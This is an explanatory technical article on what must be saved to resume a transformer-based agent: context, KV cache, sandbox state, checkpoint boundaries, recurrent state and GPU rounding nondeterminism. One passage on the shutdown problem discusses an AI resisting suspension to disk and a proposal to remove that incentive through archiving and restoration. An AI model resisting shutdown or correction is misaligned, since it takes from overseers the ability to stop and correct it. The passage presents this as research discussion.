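# Whether saving a transformer agent's context saves its entire working state

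## What an agent's working state consists of, and what it means to save all of it

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next and then doing it. Most agents use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Some runs last for days, and a server may crash or someone may want to pause the work, so the operator has to know what to save for the agent to resume later. A common answer is that the agent's context, roughly everything it has read and written so far, is nearly all that's needed, because the model itself doesn't change during the run. This answer has a sound basis in how transformers compute, but whether the context is enough depends on what else changes during the run and how closely the resumed run has to match the one that stopped.

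### How an agent runs

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. The weights don't change afterwards, so an agent ten hours into a job runs on the same weights as one that has just started. The context grows as the agent works. It is the full sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model conditions on, including the instructions, the user's request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

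Given a context, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The sampler, a small piece of code, picks one token, usually using a random number, and appends it to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer sequence. The server keeps the key and value vectors that each layer has computed for each past token in a KV cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. When existing text arrives all at once, the server builds the cache in a single pass, called prefill.

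A model only produces tokens, so another program, called the harness, has to act on them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin calls these requests "fully stateless" because Codex sends the entire conversation each time, so the server doesn't have to store anything from the previous request.

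The agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine with its own files, processes and memory. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, the agent reads and writes files, installs software and opens network ports there. The agent may also be able to read or change things outside the sandbox, through mail servers, banks and other people, for example. Restoring a copy of the agent does not undo changes outside the sandbox.

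Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the tax rate on a shop's price page, check the page on a test server, and email the result to a colleague. Almost everything except the model's weights changes during this job.

| Step | Context and KV cache | Sampler | Harness | Sandbox | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Instructions, tool descriptions and the request go in | No change | Opens a log of the session | Starts up | No change |
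| The agent edits the file | Gains the reasoning, the edit command and its result | Uses up a random number for each new token | Marks a tool call as pending, then as done | One file on disk differs | No change |
| The agent starts the test server and loads the page | Gains the commands, a line that the server is listening on port 8000, and the text of the page | As above | As above, with a timer for the command | Gains a running process with its own memory, an open port and a log file | No change |
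| The agent sends the email | Gains the message and the word "sent" | As above | Records that the user approved the sending | Perhaps no change | A message sits in the colleague's inbox |

The context grows at every step, but most of what it gains from the tools is description. For example, it contains the words "listening on port 8000" but not the server itself. It looks like the natural thing to save because it includes some mention of the edited file, the running server and the sent email.

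### The claim in its strongest form

Write θ for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far. A transformer's probabilities for the next token are then

p = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ)

and the function takes no other input. There is no private notebook in which the model could keep a plan it has not written down, apart from cached vectors that the server can compute again from the tokens. Two servers with the same weights and the same tokens should arrive at the same probabilities, whatever either of them was doing a minute earlier. Add the state of the tools, since the next file listing or web page comes from there, and the record seems complete. In its strongest form, then, the claim is that the tokens plus the state of the tools are the agent's entire progress. The popular version is shorter: for a transformer, nothing exists outside the context window.

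*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the part about the model. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its result to it. The paper shows that the next-token probabilities are a deterministic function of these vectors at any layer, and that the KV cache adds no information to them. The vectors start as fixed entries that the model looks up for each token, so the probabilities are also a deterministic function of the text.

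This result is about probabilities, and a run consists of actual tokens. To get from one to the other the sampler needs a random number u:

xₜ₊₁ = g(p, u)

Saving the tokens does not save the state of the random number generator. The argument also depends on the weights being frozen. Researchers have built language models that keep training while they read, and for such a model the tokens alone would not determine the probabilities. One would also have to save the altered weights.

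The companies that sell agent systems make a narrower claim. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, splits an agent into a session (a log of everything that happened, which the system only ever adds to), a harness and a sandbox. The log sits outside the harness, so "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash". A new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event. OpenAI makes a similar promise about the sandbox in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which announces a toolkit for building agents. It says that "losing a sandbox container does not mean losing the run", provided that the agent's state is kept outside the container and the toolkit has a snapshot to restore. Neither company says that a log of tokens will bring back a running process. That isn't part of the strong claim either, which counts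 the tools' state separately, though people who repeat the short version tend to leave out the tools' state.

### Which text counts as the context

Even the tokens are easy to save incorrectly, because several things look like the context but differ from it. A context window has a maximum length. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) puts it at 200,000 tokens for the models then current and perhaps a million for the best, against roughly 10,000 for one academic paper. Before an agent runs out of room, the harness or the provider compacts the context by replacing it with something shorter, often a summary. From then on, the model conditions on the shorter version. A log may still hold the full history, but replaying it would put the model in a state that the interrupted run was not in. Anthropic's engineers likewise warn that their own session log is not the context window, and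 that a harness may transform events from the log before the model receives them.

Waites tested how completely compaction cuts a model off from its past. With the threshold set to zero, a single message triggered compaction, and a second model summarized 3,404 tokens in 541. When Waites asked the agent whether it had been through compaction, it said no. It described the summary in its context accurately but took it for a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. After Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same prompts answered correctly. This is only one informal trial, but it fits the theory well, because the model had nothing it could recognize as evidence of compaction until the count was added.

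The transcript that a user can see and save may also omit part of the context. Bolin points out that a client of OpenAI's interface sends a list of items, and the server arranges them into the prompt and puts its own system message in front. An early version of the Codex harness had a bug that listed the available tools in an inconsistent order. This caused cache misses, because the server can reuse its cached work only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. It also meant that one saved conversation could turn into different token sequences on different requests. Anyone who wants to restore the model's state has to save either the tokens themselves or the inputs along with the exact code that turns them into tokens.

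### What a checkpoint covers

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent system as a set of components, such as the conversation, the workspace files and the tool runtime, each of which changes at its own pace. A checkpoint saves some or all of these components so that work can resume from them, and its recovery boundary separates the components it covers from the rest. After a restore, the components inside the boundary return to their saved state, while those outside it may keep their present state, restart, or be recovered from another source. The outside world stays as it is. The paper notes that even a checkpoint that covers every component need not restore everything the run depends on.

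They examined twelve checkpointing systems and found three typical boundaries, each of which would cut the price-page job in a different place:

- Framework checkpoints, as in LangGraph, save the messages, the intermediate results and the list of pending steps. They would keep the agent's record of having changed the tax rate and leave the file itself to chance.
- Workspace checkpoints, as in the coding agent Cline and the general-purpose agent Hermes, save project files. They would keep the corrected page and lose the test server. Hermes also leaves out any file larger than 10 MB by default.
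- Checkpoints of the whole operating system or virtual machine, as in E2B, save files, memory and running processes. They would keep the server too, though not the colleague's inbox.

Combining parts of an agent's state from different times can be worse than missing a part. Cline lets a user restore the files while keeping the conversation, or the other way round. If the user restores only the files to a point before the edit, the agent's context records a corrected tax rate that is no longer on the disk. The files and the context are each faithful copies of something that existed, but they never existed together.

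*TenonAgent* (2026), which describes a system that shuts sandboxes down between actions to free memory, sets out when a sandbox can safely be discarded and rebuilt from files. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox. Each action must run as a fresh process and must have finished, along with every process it started. Whatever later actions need must be in designated folders, and none of them may depend on a background program, an open network connection or a live interpreter left over from an earlier action. The price-page job meets these conditions after the edit, but not once the test server is running. In that case the TenonAgent controller keeps the sandbox running and doesn't free its memory.

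### Three standards for a restored agent

Whether a checkpoint saved "everything" also depends on what the restored agent has to do. Under the exact standard, it must produce the same tokens the uninterrupted agent would have produced. Under the statistical standard, it must have the same probabilities over what it does next, but individual runs may differ. Under the task standard, it must be able to finish the task as well as the uninterrupted agent would have.

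Suppose a checkpoint made right after the file edit saves the tokens and the project files, but not the position of the random number generator, and the model gives a 70% chance to starting the server next and 30% to running automatic tests first. The restored agent has the same probabilities if the hardware computes the same numbers, which real servers do not guarantee. In that case, the checkpoint meets the statistical standard. It fails the exact standard because the original run might have started the server next, while the restored run runs the tests first. It meets the task standard because both sequences end with a checked page and an email.

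If the same kind of checkpoint is taken a minute later, when the server is running, the restored context includes the line about port 8000, but nothing in the rebuilt sandbox is listening on that port. The probabilities for the agent's next command are still the same as in the uninterrupted run. But if that command loads the page, the sandbox returns a connection error, and from then on the probabilities differ from those of the uninterrupted run. The checkpoint therefore fails both the exact and the statistical standards. It probably still passes the task standard, because a competent agent reads the error and restarts the server. Anthropic's design relies on this kind of repair. When a container dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can retry in a new container. The repair takes more work if the server held something only in memory, such as a shopping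 basket that took twenty steps to fill, and it fails if the agent can't fill the basket again.

A save can meet the exact standard and still fail one of the others. Suppose we save everything, including the state of the random number generator, just before the agent sends the email, and restore it after the email has gone out. The restored agent can produce the same tokens as before, which would send the colleague the email a second time.

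### Why people want to save an agent

Engineers save an agent's state mostly for practical reasons, and the task standard is usually the one they need. Anthropic first ran each agent's session, harness and sandbox in one container, so when a container failed, the session was lost. Long waits are as common a reason to save state as crashes. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, a Google tutorial, Saboo and Dong (2026) give the examples of hiring paperwork that takes two weeks and invoice disputes that stall for days until a vendor replies. The agent is idle for most of that time but must be able to resume when the reply comes.

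AI safety researchers have a different reason to ask. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, describes the difficulty of building an advanced AI that will "suspend itself safely to disk" at the press of a button without objecting to the button or trying to stop anyone from pressing it. Avoiding suspension helps an AI achieve almost any goal, even bringing somebody coffee. A short forum proposal, *The AI Shutdown Problem Solution through Commitment to Archiving and Periodic Restoration*, aims to remove this incentive. Under the proposal, people would publicly commit never to shut an AI down permanently. They would archive its data and run it occasionally on smaller machines, so that its total running time would be unlimited over an unlimited future. The AI's expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would then stay the same, and it would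 have less reason to resist.

That argument does not need the exact standard, because an average over outcomes depends only on the odds of each outcome. A restored agent with the same chances of success has lost nothing by drawing different tokens. But those chances also depend on the state of the world at the time of the restore, which changes while the archive is in storage. The proposal concedes part of this: "Time-sensitive tasks may be an exception", it says, adding that there is no rush in building paperclips. This exception covers many tasks. If the colleague needs the corrected price page before a noon meeting, an agent restored the next morning has already failed, even if every byte was saved.

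The proposal mentions Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an AI that could one day be revived from a checkpoint. A commenter asked what there was to checkpoint, given that such models have no long-term memory, and the reply was that the checkpoint meant the weights. Restoring the weights would bring back the same model with the same tendencies. But the weights contain nothing about a particular job, so an agent stopped between the edit and the email would come back with no trace of the request or the work.

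## Deleting the cached activations and rebuilding them from the text

Operators who save an agent's context usually leave out the KV cache, because it is large and the server can compute it again. Suppose the server in the price-page job crashes right after the file edit. The tokens are on disk, but the keys and values were only in the graphics card's memory. If the model is an ordinary transformer and the server had not altered its cache, running the tokens through the model again reproduces every key and value, apart from rounding differences. But servers sometimes alter the cache, and some newer models keep state other than keys and values, so the text alone may not be enough to rebuild what was lost.

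### How the text determines the cache

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each token's residual vector passes up through all of them. Write h(ℓ, i) for the vector of token number i as it enters layer ℓ. Qasim and colleagues give the layer's key and value for that token as

K(ℓ, i) = R(i) · Wₖ(ℓ) · norm(h(ℓ, i))

V(ℓ, i) = Wᵥ(ℓ) · norm(h(ℓ, i))

Here norm rescales the vector, and Wₖ(ℓ) and Wᵥ(ℓ) are weight matrices. R(i) rotates the key by an angle that depends on the token's position, which lets the model use the distance between tokens. To process a token, the layer computes a query vector in much the same way and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It then sums the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The layer adds this sum to the residual vector, then adds the output of a small feed-forward network to get h(ℓ + 1, i).

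The keys and values depend on nothing but the tokens and the weights, by induction over the layers:

1. The vector that enters the bottom layer, h(0, i), is the lookup-table entry for token i, so it depends only on the token.
2. Suppose the vectors entering layer ℓ depend only on the tokens. The layer computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors, using fixed weights and the positions. Attention and the feed-forward network use nothing else, so the vectors entering layer ℓ + 1 also depend only on the tokens.
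3. The same step carries the argument from the bottom of the stack to the top.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vectors stay the same as the text grows. A server can therefore cache them, and a prefill over the finished text yields the same entries that the server first computed one token at a time.

### The deletion experiment

Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models from four families, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They asked each model to explain in simple terms why the sky is blue, and generated 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once without it, running the whole sequence through the model again for every new token. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so needs no random number. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both times, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as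 long.

This is a small test, with one short prompt and 180 tokens in all. Greedy decoding also hides small differences, since a shift in the probabilities changes the output only if it changes which token is most likely. But the algebra already predicts the result, so the experiment mostly checks that real software matches that prediction. The paper also has a stricter check, which compares the rebuilt keys and values with the cached ones number by number. In layers with ordinary attention, the largest difference is exactly zero in every number format tested. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the first paper, reports the same result on 12 models with up to 32 billion weights and on three kinds of processor.

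### Whether one stored vector can serve every layer

Qasim and colleagues also propose KV-Direct, a way to save memory. The server keeps a single residual vector for each token instead of the token's keys and values, which it recomputes when needed. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, the vector takes 5,120 bytes and the keys and values take 139,264, a 27-fold saving. According to the paper, one vector serves all the layers.

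The equations don't quite support this. The key at layer 20 is a projection of the residual vector at layer 20, which differs from the one at layer 0. To get the layer-20 vector, the server can store a vector for each of Gemma's 34 layers, which takes 174,080 bytes per token, more than the cache it replaces. Or it can store only the layer-0 vector and run the tokens through the layers again. The paper seems to mix the two methods. Its memory figure counts one vector per token, but its compute estimate, one normalization and a matrix multiplication per token at each layer, is right only if that layer's vector is already available. Its pseudocode also stores a vector inside the loop over layers. So the 27-fold memory saving and the finding that recomputing can be up to five times faster than reading the cache probably come from different methods.

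The follow-up paper makes the same distinction. Li and colleagues tried using a stored vector directly at a deeper layer, without running the layers in between, and got wrong keys and values in all 34 cases where the test applied. When they ran those layers, one vector per token was enough, but this saved little time. For Gemma 3 4B and a text of 32,768 tokens, rebuilding the cache took 17.0 seconds from single vectors and 18.7 seconds with an ordinary prefill from the text. The small saving is about what one would expect, since the bottom vector is just a lookup-table entry that the token's number would have retrieved anyway. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by storing a compressed copy of each layer's input.

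None of this affects the claim that the cache is redundant, because the tokens determine the cache whether or not KV-Direct saves as much memory as reported.

The exception that Qasim and colleagues report is also narrower than it looks. In 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, a token can attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Rebuilt values in these layers were exact, but rebuilt keys were not, because the method rotated each key for its token's position in the whole text, while the cache had used the position in the window. These errors lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues rebuilt the keys exactly, even for texts longer than the window, by storing each token's position, which takes four bytes, and using each layer's own rotation setting.

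The missing part was therefore the bookkeeping about positions. A normal prefill does this bookkeeping itself, and in the 30-token test Gemma produced matching tokens, as did the other five models. That text was too short to fill a sliding window, so the test is weak evidence about longer texts. But the induction also holds for sliding windows, because the window is a fixed rule about which tokens may attend to which.

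### Conditions for an exact rebuild

Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose that a personal assistant should store the KV cache of every past conversation and load it again when the user asks about something said months ago. They need to know when a loaded cache is as good as reading the conversation afresh. Their answer is a lemma: loading the cache of a text A and appending a text B is mathematically identical to a prefill of A followed by B, provided that

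- the tokens before B are the same, including any fixed instructions at the start;
- the weights are the same, since another model would turn the same tokens into different vectors;
- the positions continue, so that if A occupies positions 0 to N − 1, B starts at N, with the same rotation settings;
- the attention masks are the same, meaning the rules about which tokens may attend to which;
- the cache is as the model computed it, without later rounding or pruning;
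- the arithmetic is ideal.

The last condition excludes rounding, which can differ from run to run on real servers. The others are the inputs to the induction, and they are easy to violate by accident. If a harness adds a line with today's date to the top of the prompt when it resumes a job, every later token moves to a new position and can attend to the added line. The old cache is then wrong from that line onwards, and a fresh prefill gives the state of a slightly different run.

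When the conditions hold, a rebuilt cache meets the statistical standard. It also meets the exact standard if the sampler is greedy or the operator has saved the sampler's random state.

Kfir and Kfir derive the lemma from the way transformers compute and haven't yet measured it on a working system. Still, their design treats the text as the "memory of record" and keeps the cache only to save the time of rereading it. If the cache is damaged or the operator switches to another model, the assistant goes back to the text.

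### How large the cache is

The figure of 139,264 bytes per token for Gemma 3 4B comes from multiplying 2 (a key and a value) by 34 layers, 4 key-value heads per layer, 256 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. At that rate, the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes

139,264 × 100,000 ≈ 13.9 billion bytes,

or about 14 GB. The tokens themselves are just numbers in a vocabulary list. At four bytes each they take 400,000 bytes, or 0.4 MB, which is about 35,000 times less.

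For Gemma, 14 GB is an overestimate, because a sensible server discards entries that have left the sliding window. The five full-attention layers need 20,480 bytes per token, or about 2 GB for the whole context, and with a window of 1,024 tokens the other 29 layers add only about 0.12 GB. But 14 GB is realistic for other small models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has full attention in every layer and needs 131,072 bytes per token, or 13.1 GB for 100,000 tokens. Kfir and Kfir estimate that an assistant handling 30,000 tokens a day would build up 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes of cache in a year, depending on the model, compared with about 49 MB of text.

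So saving the cache instead of the text mostly means using more disk space to shorten the wait. A prefill of 18.7 seconds is slow for a server that switches between users every few seconds, but it hardly matters for an agent that has been waiting two weeks for a vendor's reply.

### From the activations back to the text

Conversely, the model's internal vectors almost always determine the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token. This holds even though many individual operations inside a transformer discard information. Normalization, for example, gives the same output for a vector and for twice that vector.

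Their proof fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and looks at the distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the vector of the last token after the final layer. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so d is too. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which the vectors differ. If the prompts first differ at some early token, for example, one can set an attention head so that the last token attends almost entirely to that position. Hence d is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights give distinct vectors with probability one. Training doesn't undo this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend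 a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers and weights that nobody set deliberately. If an engineer gives two words the same entry in the lookup table, prompts that differ only in those words become indistinguishable. Computers also round numbers, so two vectors that differ in theory could coincide in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any of the models they tested. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no two vectors that coincided.

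They then recovered prompts from the vectors. Their algorithm requires the vectors of all tokens at one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one gives the observed vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same theorem and likewise treats the remaining problem as how to compute the input text efficiently.

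The text and the internal vectors are therefore interchangeable in an undisturbed run. But the theorem covers only vectors that the model computed from some prompt. A cache contains billions of numbers, and most combinations of values don't correspond to any prompt. Someone who edits the cache directly can therefore put the model in a state that no text would have produced.

### When the server drops or rounds part of the cache

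Many servers evict some cache entries or quantise them (store each number with fewer bits), mainly because the full cache doesn't fit in memory. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems*, Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to 4 bits runs out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card after generating about 24,000 tokens. Hard problems can need more than that.

Eviction causes trouble when later tokens have already attended to the evicted entries. Suppose the user in the price-page job writes that the new tax rate is 21%. The agent writes a plan, and the plan's tokens attend to the rate as the model processes them, so their vectors carry some trace of it. If the server then evicts the entries for the user's message, new tokens can't attend to the rate directly, but they can still get the trace from the plan.

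To rebuild this state correctly, the server has to process the full text with a mask that lets each token attend only to entries that still existed when the original run reached it. An ordinary prefill of the full text also restores the entries for the user's message, which gives the restored model access to more than the interrupted one had. A prefill of only the surviving tokens computes the plan's vectors without the message, so they carry no trace of it.

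Rebuilding a cache after the server has evicted entries requires knowing which entries it evicted, in which layers and heads, and after which token. If the server follows a fixed rule, such as keeping the latest 512 tokens, recording the rule is enough. Other methods keep the entries that have received the most attention. These should make the same choices in a replay, but a rounding difference could change a close ranking, so logging the choices is safer.

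Quantising raises a similar ordering problem. A token late in the run attends to entries the server has already rounded. If the restored server reads the whole text at full precision and rounds only at the end, the later vectors differ slightly from the originals. The log must therefore record how and when the server rounded each entry. Kfir and Kfir warn that it isn't enough for two caches to use the same number format, because the states may have developed differently before they were stored.

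Li and colleagues measured how much such methods change a model's predictions from those it makes with its full cache. Using Qwen3-1.7B and 16 texts, they gave every method the same roughly 16,000 tokens and checked how often the most probable next token differed over the next 32 steps. They also ran three tests of usefulness. The table includes two of them, finding a passage in a long document and answering HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts. In these tests, each method read all but the last token of the prompt before cutting down its cache, so the evicted tokens had already affected the entries that remained.

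| Method | What stays in the cache | Most probable token differs | Passage retrieval (%) | HotpotQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | Everything | 0% | 94.4 | 39.6 |
| KIVI, 4-bit | All tokens, rounded | 3.5% | 95.0 | 41.7 |
| H2O | A fifth of the tokens, half for past attention and half for being recent | 9.2% | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| SnapKV | 2,048 selected tokens | 11.5% | 94.4 | 42.1 |
| KIVI, 2-bit | All tokens, rounded more coarsely | 16.0% | 80.0 | 35.6 |
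| StreamingLLM | The first 4 tokens and the latest 512 | 22.9% | 16.1 | 19.7 |
| Recent window | The latest 516 tokens | 63.7% | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The differences show roughly how much error rebuilding a full cache introduces for an agent that had been running on a reduced one. With SnapKV, the most probable token changes in about one step out of nine, so the rebuilt agent fails the exact and statistical standards. But it finds passages just as often and scores about as well on the questions, so it would probably meet the task standard. An agent that had been working with only a recent window would improve, because the rebuild restores everything it had lost access to, but it would not be continuing from where it stopped.

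These results come from one small model. Qasim and colleagues report much larger gaps for eviction, with only 5% to 28% of tokens matching the full cache. But they let the models generate 50 tokens freely, so one early difference could change all the later tokens. Giving every method the same tokens, as Li and colleagues do, is the better way to compare states.

### When someone edits or reorders the cache

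Some systems rearrange the cache on purpose. Yandex Research's *The KV cache as an agent runtime* describes Hogwild! Inference, in which several copies of a model work on one problem and read each other's tokens as they are generated. With two workers, each one's view of the cache contains the prompt, then the other worker's tokens, then its own. The server stores each block once and rotates the queries so that the same block can appear at a different position in each view.

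No single transcript is enough to rebuild these cached activations. If an operator saves Alice's tokens followed by Bob's and runs a prefill, the order matches Bob's view, but the vectors for Alice's tokens are wrong. Alice attended to Bob's tokens while generating hers, and she can't do so in the prefill because his tokens come after hers. A sufficient log would record the order of the blocks in each view and how far each worker had got when the other produced each token. That timing depends on how fast the hardware ran, so nobody could work it out from the text afterwards.

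The problem takes a simpler form when documents are cached separately. Kfir and Kfir describe CacheBlend, which computes a cache for each chunk of text on its own, joins the caches, and then recomputes part of the joined cache. In the parts it doesn't recompute, tokens in a later chunk have never attended to an earlier one. An ordinary prefill of the same text would add the missing attention, which might well improve the answers but would not restore the original state. Restoring it requires a record of where the chunks began and which entries the system recomputed.

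In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues train a second network to rewrite the cache. Whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning, this network changes the latest entries and a small selection of older ones. The text doesn't change, but the model scores up to 6.6 percentage points higher on some mathematics tests. A prefill with the main model alone would produce the cache without these rewrites. Reproducing them also requires the second network's weights and running that network at the same points in the text, but nothing else if it adds no randomness.

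### When researchers alter the activations

The clearest case of a state that the text doesn't show comes from *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, in which vgel, Vaněk and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could notice tampering. They first computed a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with a concept such as cats or death. They added this vector to the activations in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a user's message and a prewritten reply. Then they stopped adding it, kept the cache, and asked the model whether it could detect an injected thought.

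The words were the same with and without the injection, so only the cached keys and values differed. When the prompt included a text about how transformers might inspect their own states, the injection raised the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without such a text, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Unrelated control questions showed only small shifts, which suggests that the injection didn't just make the model say yes more often. The model could also often pick the right concept from a list of nine, though it did far better with programming than with cats.

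If a server deleted this cache and rebuilt it from the text, the injection would be lost, and the probability of "yes" should fall back to about 0.8%. The restored model would then fail the statistical standard even if the arithmetic were exact and every token were preserved.

vgel and colleagues conclude that transformers are "stateful within a conversation" and that the cache works as a persistent hidden state. This is right as long as "hidden" means that the words don't spell it out. A cache can hold a great deal that the text never states. But in an ordinary run, the model would derive the same things again from the same text. Here it can't, because the extra information came from the researchers. They could restore it easily, though. A log with the steering vector, its strength, the layers and the affected tokens is tiny next to the cache, and adding the same vector during a new prefill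 would recreate the altered state.

### Recurrent state and reasoning in vectors

Some newer models replace part of the attention with recurrent layers. Such a layer doesn't keep an entry for each token. It has a state of fixed size, S, which it updates as it reads:

S(t) = G(S(t − 1), h(t))

where h(t) is the vector of the current token and G is a fixed function. Kfir and Kfir discuss Kimi Linear, which combines layers of this kind with layers that do keep something for each token. They put its storage at about 8,100 bytes per token plus a fixed amount per conversation, compared with 31,000 to 328,000 bytes per token for the models without recurrent layers.

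This state starts from a fixed value and changes only through G, so the tokens determine it just as they determine a KV cache. The earlier induction still works, with one more step for each token. An operator who has the whole text can rebuild the state by processing the text from the beginning.

Returning to an earlier point in the text is harder with a recurrent layer than with a transformer. To rewind a transformer by 1,000 tokens, the server deletes the last 1,000 entries of the cache. A recurrent layer has overwritten its state 1,000 times since then, and in general nobody can compute the old state from the new one. The server must either have saved a copy of the old state or read the text again from the start. A coding tool that lets users return to any earlier message would need to keep many such copies or make users wait while the server rereads the text.

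Models that reason in vectors need more than the visible text. An ordinary model leaves a token behind at every step of its reasoning. Some experimental models skip this for a while and take a vector as the next input. Oomerjee and colleagues describe a growing line of work that moves extra computation into a model's internal vectors in this and other ways. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the vectors that take the place of words. Then

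z₁ = F(θ, x₁, …, xₜ)

z₂ = F(θ, x₁, …, xₜ, z₁)

and so on until the model returns to words. If nothing random enters, the vectors still depend only on the earlier text and the weights. To restore them, the log has to say where the model switched to vectors and for how many steps. The server can then run those steps again. If the method adds random noise to the vectors, for example to make the model try different ideas, the log must contain the noise as well, or the vectors themselves.

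The vectors take little space to store. In a model as wide as Gemma 3 4B, each takes 5,120 bytes, so a thousand steps of reasoning take about 5 MB, while the keys and values for the same steps would take 139 MB. The danger is that the operator saves only the words. Prefilling those words skips the reasoning done in the vectors, so the restored model continues without it.

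## One thousand identical requests that gave eighty different answers

Kfir and Kfir's lemma about reloading a cache assumes ideal arithmetic, but real servers round almost every number they compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, reports a test of how much rounding can change a model's output. The company sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. It set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, where the sampler always picks the most likely token. With ideal arithmetic, all the answers would have been the same, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times.

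All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The weights and the text were identical at that point, and the sampler used no random numbers, so something else caused the difference.

### Why other users' requests change the sums

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a language model adds up thousands of products to get one number in one layer.

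Thinking Machines Lab found that running a language model normally involves no sum whose order depends on which core of the graphics card (GPU) finishes first. The same matrix multiplication also gave identical bits 1,000 times in a row. The cores' unpredictable timing, which many engineers blamed for the varying order, is therefore not the main cause.

The order of addition changes because the server runs requests from many users through the model in batches of varying size. When the batch is large, each core can compute complete sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel (the program that runs on the GPU) may split each sum into parts, give them to different cores and add up the partial results, which groups the same numbers differently. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can't see or control.

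In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B answered a prompt alone and in several batches, always with greedy decoding. The output changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128, so a larger batch doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference. The test used a single prompt, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of load. The text of the answer changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, so most of the differences were in how the model explained its solution.

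### Rounding in a rebuilt cache

The order of the additions can also depend on how much of a sequence is already cached. Attention kernels process keys in blocks, and Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with blocks of 32. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is cached and the server reads all 128 tokens at once, the kernel needs only four. The partial sums then cover different tokens and can round differently. The result of attention feeds into the next layer, so the keys and values there can change too.

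A restored agent is in this situation because it generated its text one token at a time, while the new server reads that text in one prefill. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Vosti*. They had a model generate a response, then gave the prompt and successive pieces of the response to a fresh copy of the server program. At each position they compared the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. With Llama 3.1 8B and the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, the logits matched bit for bit at only 53 of 384 positions.

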